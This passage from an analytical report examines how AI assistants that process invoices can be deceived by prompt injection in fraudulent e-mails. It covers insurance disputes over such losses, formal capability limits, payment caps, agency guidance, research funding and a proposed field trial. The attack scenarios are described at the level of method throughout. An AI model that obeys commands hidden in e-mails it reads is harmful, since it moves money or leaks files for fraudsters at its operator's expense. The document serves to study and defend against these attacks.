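Apache and American Tooling had suffered nearly the same fraud, essentially case B, and both policies covered the use of a computer to "fraudulently cause a transfer". The Fifth Circuit regarded the e-mail as incidental. Apache's staff had made a further phone call to check the request, though to a number the fraudsters supplied, and then chose to pay. The court reasoned that if an e-mail were enough, computer fraud cover would extend to almost any fraud. The Sixth Circuit found that the deceptive e-mails had directly caused the loss even though employees made the payments. It thought the insurer could have limited its policy to hacking if it had meant to.

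In *Medidata*, the fraudsters used code that made the e-mail system display the president's name and picture beside their messages. The Second Circuit treated this as an attack on the computer system itself and held that the attack still caused the loss, even though employees took part in the transfer.

With an AI assistant, the computer receives the e-mail and sends the money itself. No employee decides anything in between, so the step that troubled the Fifth Circuit is gone. On a literal reading, "fraudulently cause a transfer" fits this situation better than it fits a misled clerk. Case A also resembles *Medidata*, because the attacker's text changes what the firm's system does.

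The insurer's best reply is the *Universal American* decision, which of the four comes closest to involving a deceived machine. Universal, a health insurer, said that its system paid the great majority of claims without human review. Its policy covered the "fraudulent entry" of data. The court held that this meant breaking into the system, not submitting false information through a channel the sender was allowed to use. Under that wording, case B would probably fail, because a fraudster who e-mails a false invoice to a public address has not broken into anything. Case A could go either way, because the sender was free to write to the mailbox but had no right to command the program reading it.

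Many insurers now sell separate cover for social engineering, often with a lower limit. It commonly applies when somebody misleads an employee, which crime policies commonly define as a natural person. A loss caused by deceiving an AI assistant could therefore fall outside both this cover and cover for hacking, because the fraudster neither hacked a computer nor fooled a human.

The firm may argue for both views at once. To claim for computer fraud, it would say that an attacker manipulated its software. To claim for social engineering, it would say that the assistant was doing a clerk's job and was deceived as a clerk would be. The insurer would argue the opposite each time. A clause covering payments made by "an employee or software acting for the firm" would avoid the dispute, and a firm should ask for one before it lets an assistant make payments. It should also check whether the policy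 requires someone to confirm new bank details by phone, because the firm could lose its cover if the assistant skips this step.

Insurers have reason to treat software differently from staff, because the same trick can work on many copies of a program at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $30,000 because a criminal fools a clerk. If these mistakes are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $300,000, and the chance of more than 20 in a year is well under 1%. Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same assistant and a criminal finds a message that works on half of them. The insurer could face 500 claims, or $15 million, in a week. A low average failure rate doesn't prevent this, so an insurer has good reason to insist on payment caps that work even when every copy of the assistant has been fooled.

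## What each view says research should work on

Insurers can require payment caps now, but firms would rather have an assistant that seldom needs them. Whether researchers should try to build such an assistant or improve the caps depends partly on which view is right. On the software view, they should work on models and systems that separate instructions from data, ideally with proofs of what an attacker cannot make them do. On the susceptibility view, they should work on limits such as payment caps, on detecting and recovering from attacks, and on gathering data about real ones. The human analogy also suggests teaching assistants to check claims as a careful clerk would.

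### Proofs about what an agent cannot do

CaMeL offers a guarantee but makes a general-purpose assistant far less useful, so the obvious goal for the software view is a guarantee that preserves more of the assistant's usefulness. One line of work returns to capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy. In *LACUNA* (2026), each agent gets only the capabilities its task requires, and software checks the agent's code against them before running it. If an invoice assistant had no capability for forwarding mail, any program it wrote to forward mail would fail the check, even if a stranger's e-mail had led the model to write it.

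A Swiss National Science Foundation grant for programming-language research, "Capabilities for Typing Resources and Effects", supported related work, *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). Budgets for AI security therefore probably leave out some of the research that serves the software view.

A proof needs an exact statement. For example, a designer could prove that the payment software never lets the assistant pay an account outside the supplier register. "The assistant never pays a fraudster" is not exact enough to prove, because no program contains the facts about who is a fraudster.

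### Limits, recovery and real attacks

People who expect the assistant to be fooled anyway want research on how much damage would follow. Anthropic told CAISI in March 2026 that this is a more productive question than whether an attacker can compromise the model. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, its tools, the program that runs the model in a loop, and the computer environment. Most security testing concentrates on the model, although the program and the environment largely determine the consequences of a failure.

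Researchers working on recovery would study how long a firm has to notice a mistake. If the bank holds every payment to a new account for 24 hours, staff or software have a day to detect a fraud, and researchers can measure how often they do. There is no such delay when a file leaks, so recovery research helps more with payments than with secrets.

This programme also needs data that laboratories can't produce. The expected-loss calculation starts with the number of attacks per year, which no benchmark measures. Anthropic drew its list of threats from its own research and simulated attacks, not from observed incidents. In March, it thought most attackers still earned more from phishing and ransomware than they would from targeting agents. The invoice campaign that Sublime Security found in October suggests some criminals now do both.

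New arrangements for reporting incidents may miss cases in which an AI agent is deceived. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out voluntary practices for developers, including notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Its definition of a "control incident" covers only actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. This excludes an assistant that obeys an attacker's hidden command, so researchers would need another source of data on such cases.

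### Teaching agents to check claims

The agents in *SEA* verified only 14.5% of the claims that needed checking, so training has plenty of room to improve them. But rewarding every check could teach agents to make checks that don't catch fraud. If an agent verifies a new bank account by replying to the e-mail that supplied it, a fraudster who sent that e-mail will confirm the account. Training should reward only checks made through a channel the sender doesn't control, such as the firm's register or a phone number already on file.

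The agent also has to recognise when a check is necessary. Anthropic reports that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice as often as in the simplest. That is encouraging for ambiguous requests, but a good forgery is not ambiguous, so an agent that checks only when it is uncertain would pay the most convincing forged invoices. Requiring confirmation for every change of bank details avoids this problem, and ordinary software can enforce that rule.

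The six security agencies advise organisations to confirm critical parts of an agent's output against several sources. They also suggest having redundant agents check one another, which would work best if the agents ran on different models.

Cryptography could give AI agents new sources to check claims against. *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, from the new research centre CCTI, describes a manufacturer's agent looking for a supplier. The supplier's agent makes claims about the company's production, emissions and finances, but the records behind them are confidential. CCTI wants to develop proofs that such claims match the records without revealing the records.

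A simpler version might help in case B. If the firm already had a trusted way to recognise the supplier's digital signature, the assistant could reject bank details the supplier hadn't signed. But the signature wouldn't show that the supplier had delivered the goods, and a proof based on a false record would still support a false claim.

### What agencies and companies have asked for

The six agencies, including the Australian Signals Directorate, ended their May 2026 guidance with three requests to researchers and security staff. One was to share threat intelligence. They point out that existing catalogues concentrate on the weaknesses of language models, while companies' reports emphasise misuse of their platforms. Attacks specific to agents may therefore go unrecorded. Another was to develop evaluations for agents, because minor changes of wording can alter the results of current tests,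 which only partly reflect real conditions.

Third, they asked for analysis of whole systems, using a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. An analyst starts with a loss to avoid, maps what controls each step, and looks for circumstances in which an apparently normal action would cause it. Suppose one assistant updates the supplier register from incoming e-mails and another pays only accounts in the register. Each might pass its own tests, but together they would let a fraudster change the register by e-mail and then collect the payment.

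In the United States, CAISI began with NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published on 8 January 2026. On 17 February it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists the initiative's aims as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, but does not give a budget.

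Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among respondents that security concerns were holding back the use of agents. Respondents wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common specific requests included:

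- a layer of conventional software that enforces rules on agents;
- an identity for each agent, with credentials limited to its task;
- monitoring, with a way to undo an agent's actions;
- more human oversight for riskier actions;
- standard evaluations.

Most of these requests are for limits or ways to catch mistakes, as the susceptibility view recommends. But the respondents were writing to a standards body, which can standardise credentials more easily than it can improve a company's model. Their requests therefore don't show that they thought improving models wasn't worthwhile.

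Industry groups also asked for research. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they wanted NIST to support work on verifying agents and to publish example implementations. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes the field as new and agents as hard to evaluate. Anthropic asked for realistic test environments that evaluators can reuse, and for more companies to publish data on how people use agents.

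NIST has since worked mainly on shared concepts. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a series on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, with comments due by 18 December.

### Published sums

The figures below come from the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, an earlier UK government announcement, ARIA's *Funded projects*, Business Quarter's *UK opens £100m AI procurement drive* (2026) and Mahmood's proposal in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (2026). ARIA is a British public agency that funds ambitious research. DARPA is the US defence research agency, and the NSF is the US National Science Foundation.

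| Programme | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund, March 2025 | £5 million, with up to £200,000 per project | AI security in general |
| The same institute's Alignment Project, February 2026 | Over £27 million for about 60 projects, including £5.6 million from OpenAI | Making advanced AI act as intended |
| ARIA's Scaling Trust | Nearly £50 million | Secure coordination between agents |
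| UK procurement scheme, September 2026 | £100 million, starting with four competitions | Agent security, health service productivity, computing efficiency and defence |
| Proposed US research through DARPA and the NSF | Tens of millions of dollars a year | AI reliability, including resistance to hijacking |

None of these programmes is only about deceived agents, so the totals don't show how much money goes to resistance and how much to limits. Scaling Trust comes closest to the third programme, and ARIA funds CCTI with £2.4 million. ARIA's separate Safeguarded AI programme supports formal verification, which suits the software view.

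The Alignment Project may not continue in its current form. In February the government promised a second round for the summer, but the AI Security Institute later announced that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

Companies' own spending is harder to count, but given the computing power involved, training GPT-Red probably cost OpenAI far more than any single grant mentioned here. Mahmood argues that private companies invest too little in reliability research because everyone benefits from a breakthrough, so governments should fund it. This argument is most convincing for work that no vendor can easily sell, such as shared records of attacks. A vendor already has a commercial reason to make its own model resistant to attacks.

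### Whether spending on resistance is wasted

The case against spending on resistance is that attackers adapt, as they did against most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested. Anthropic, which itself spends on resistance, says no model will ever be perfectly robust. On this argument, each round of training keeps a model safe for a few months, while a payment cap keeps working.

But adapting takes effort. In the competition that CAISI helped to analyse, attacks that had worked on weak models seldom worked on the strongest, so a fraudster who practises on a cheap model may not find an attack that works on a resistant one.

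Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p, brings in G dollars if it succeeds and costs c dollars to make. The fraudster profits on average only if:

p × G > c

With the invented figures used earlier, a 4% success rate and a $30,000 loss, an attempt brings in $1,200 on average. Suppose each attempt costs $50. Making the system resistant enough to halve the success rate reduces the average gain to $600, and limiting the loss to $2,000 reduces it to $80, so either measure alone leaves the fraud profitable. Together they reduce it to $40, which is less than the attempt costs, so combining resistance with limits can deter the attack.

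This calculation is too optimistic if the fraudster can reuse a successful message, because each further attempt costs almost nothing. This makes shared threat intelligence important, because if the first firm to notice the message can get it blocked everywhere within an hour, the fraudster has to pay for a new one.

A model's resistance to manipulation also matters more when no limit on its actions can contain the harm. A firm that must let an assistant read confidential files can restrict where it sends them, but it still benefits from a model that rarely tries to send them to a stranger.

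It is fairer to call training on thousands of near-copies of one attack wasteful, and PIPETTE was built to avoid this. Funders could reasonably ask applicants to test their defence against attacks that people and programs tailor to how it works.

### Whether limits remove the usefulness

The opposite argument is that a tightly limited agent is hardly worth having. Anthropic points out that if a person must approve every action, much of the efficiency disappears and they might as well do the task themselves. Mahmood calls this loss an "oversight tax" that rises with the number of agents and the complexity of their work.

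Both objections are to human approval, but many limits don't require it. Suppose the assistant handles 500 invoices a month, 450 of them from registered suppliers and below the cap. If checking an invoice takes six minutes, a person would spend 50 hours approving all of them, but only five approving the 50 exceptions. Anthropic says that a tighter boundary can let an agent work more freely inside it, because the boundary provides more of the protection.

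The objection is stronger for a general assistant, whose user can't predict what it will need. CaMeL scored zero on AgentDyn, which shows how poorly a rigid plan can suit such work. Anthropic accepts that an agent with broad access has to rely more on its other safeguards. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to CAISI's request, warns that without mature frameworks, adoption will either stall because of excessive caution or continue unchecked until a serious breach.

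The best use of research money depends on the agent. For agents that process invoices, tools for limiting what the agent can do mostly exist, so the remaining work is making them easy to install and hard to bypass. For general assistants, money is better spent on better-trained models and more flexible guarantees, because nobody yet knows how to limit these agents tightly without making them much less useful.

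### A field trial of training and limits

Anthropic says the field invests too little in studying agents after release, and that theory often predicts people's behaviour badly. In its own data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Simulations can't settle questions about how people behave with agents. Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2026) describes a pilot that will test agents against simulated colleagues and adversaries before deployment. The pilot could reveal weaknesses, but not how much limiting an agent would hinder a working accounts department.

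The study that would best guide spending is a randomised trial in real firms. Researchers would assign firms that agreed to take part to four groups:

| | Ordinary limits | Tighter limits |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Better-trained model | Group 3 | Group 4 |

The researchers would send every group the same fraudulent messages, with any payments going to accounts they controlled. They would record the money lost, the work completed, the staff time spent on checks and the number of genuine invoices delayed. Some attackers would have to revise their messages during the trial.

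A trial of this kind would need about 1,140 independent attempts per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 4% success rate from a 2% one at the usual standard of significance. Sending one message to 1,140 copies of a model would not give 1,140 independent attempts, because the copies share weaknesses. The researchers would need many different messages as well as many firms.

A vendor could start with a staged release. Anthropic first offered its browser agent to about 1,000 subscribers, then used what it learned to improve the safeguards before expanding access. A vendor could randomly vary the model and the limits within such a group, although a trial with home users would reveal little about invoice fraud.

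If the better-trained model cut losses substantially even against attackers who adapted, that would justify spending more on resistance to attacks. If tighter limits brought losses close to zero with either model and delayed few genuine payments, vendors could focus their training on harms that payment caps can't prevent, such as leaked files.
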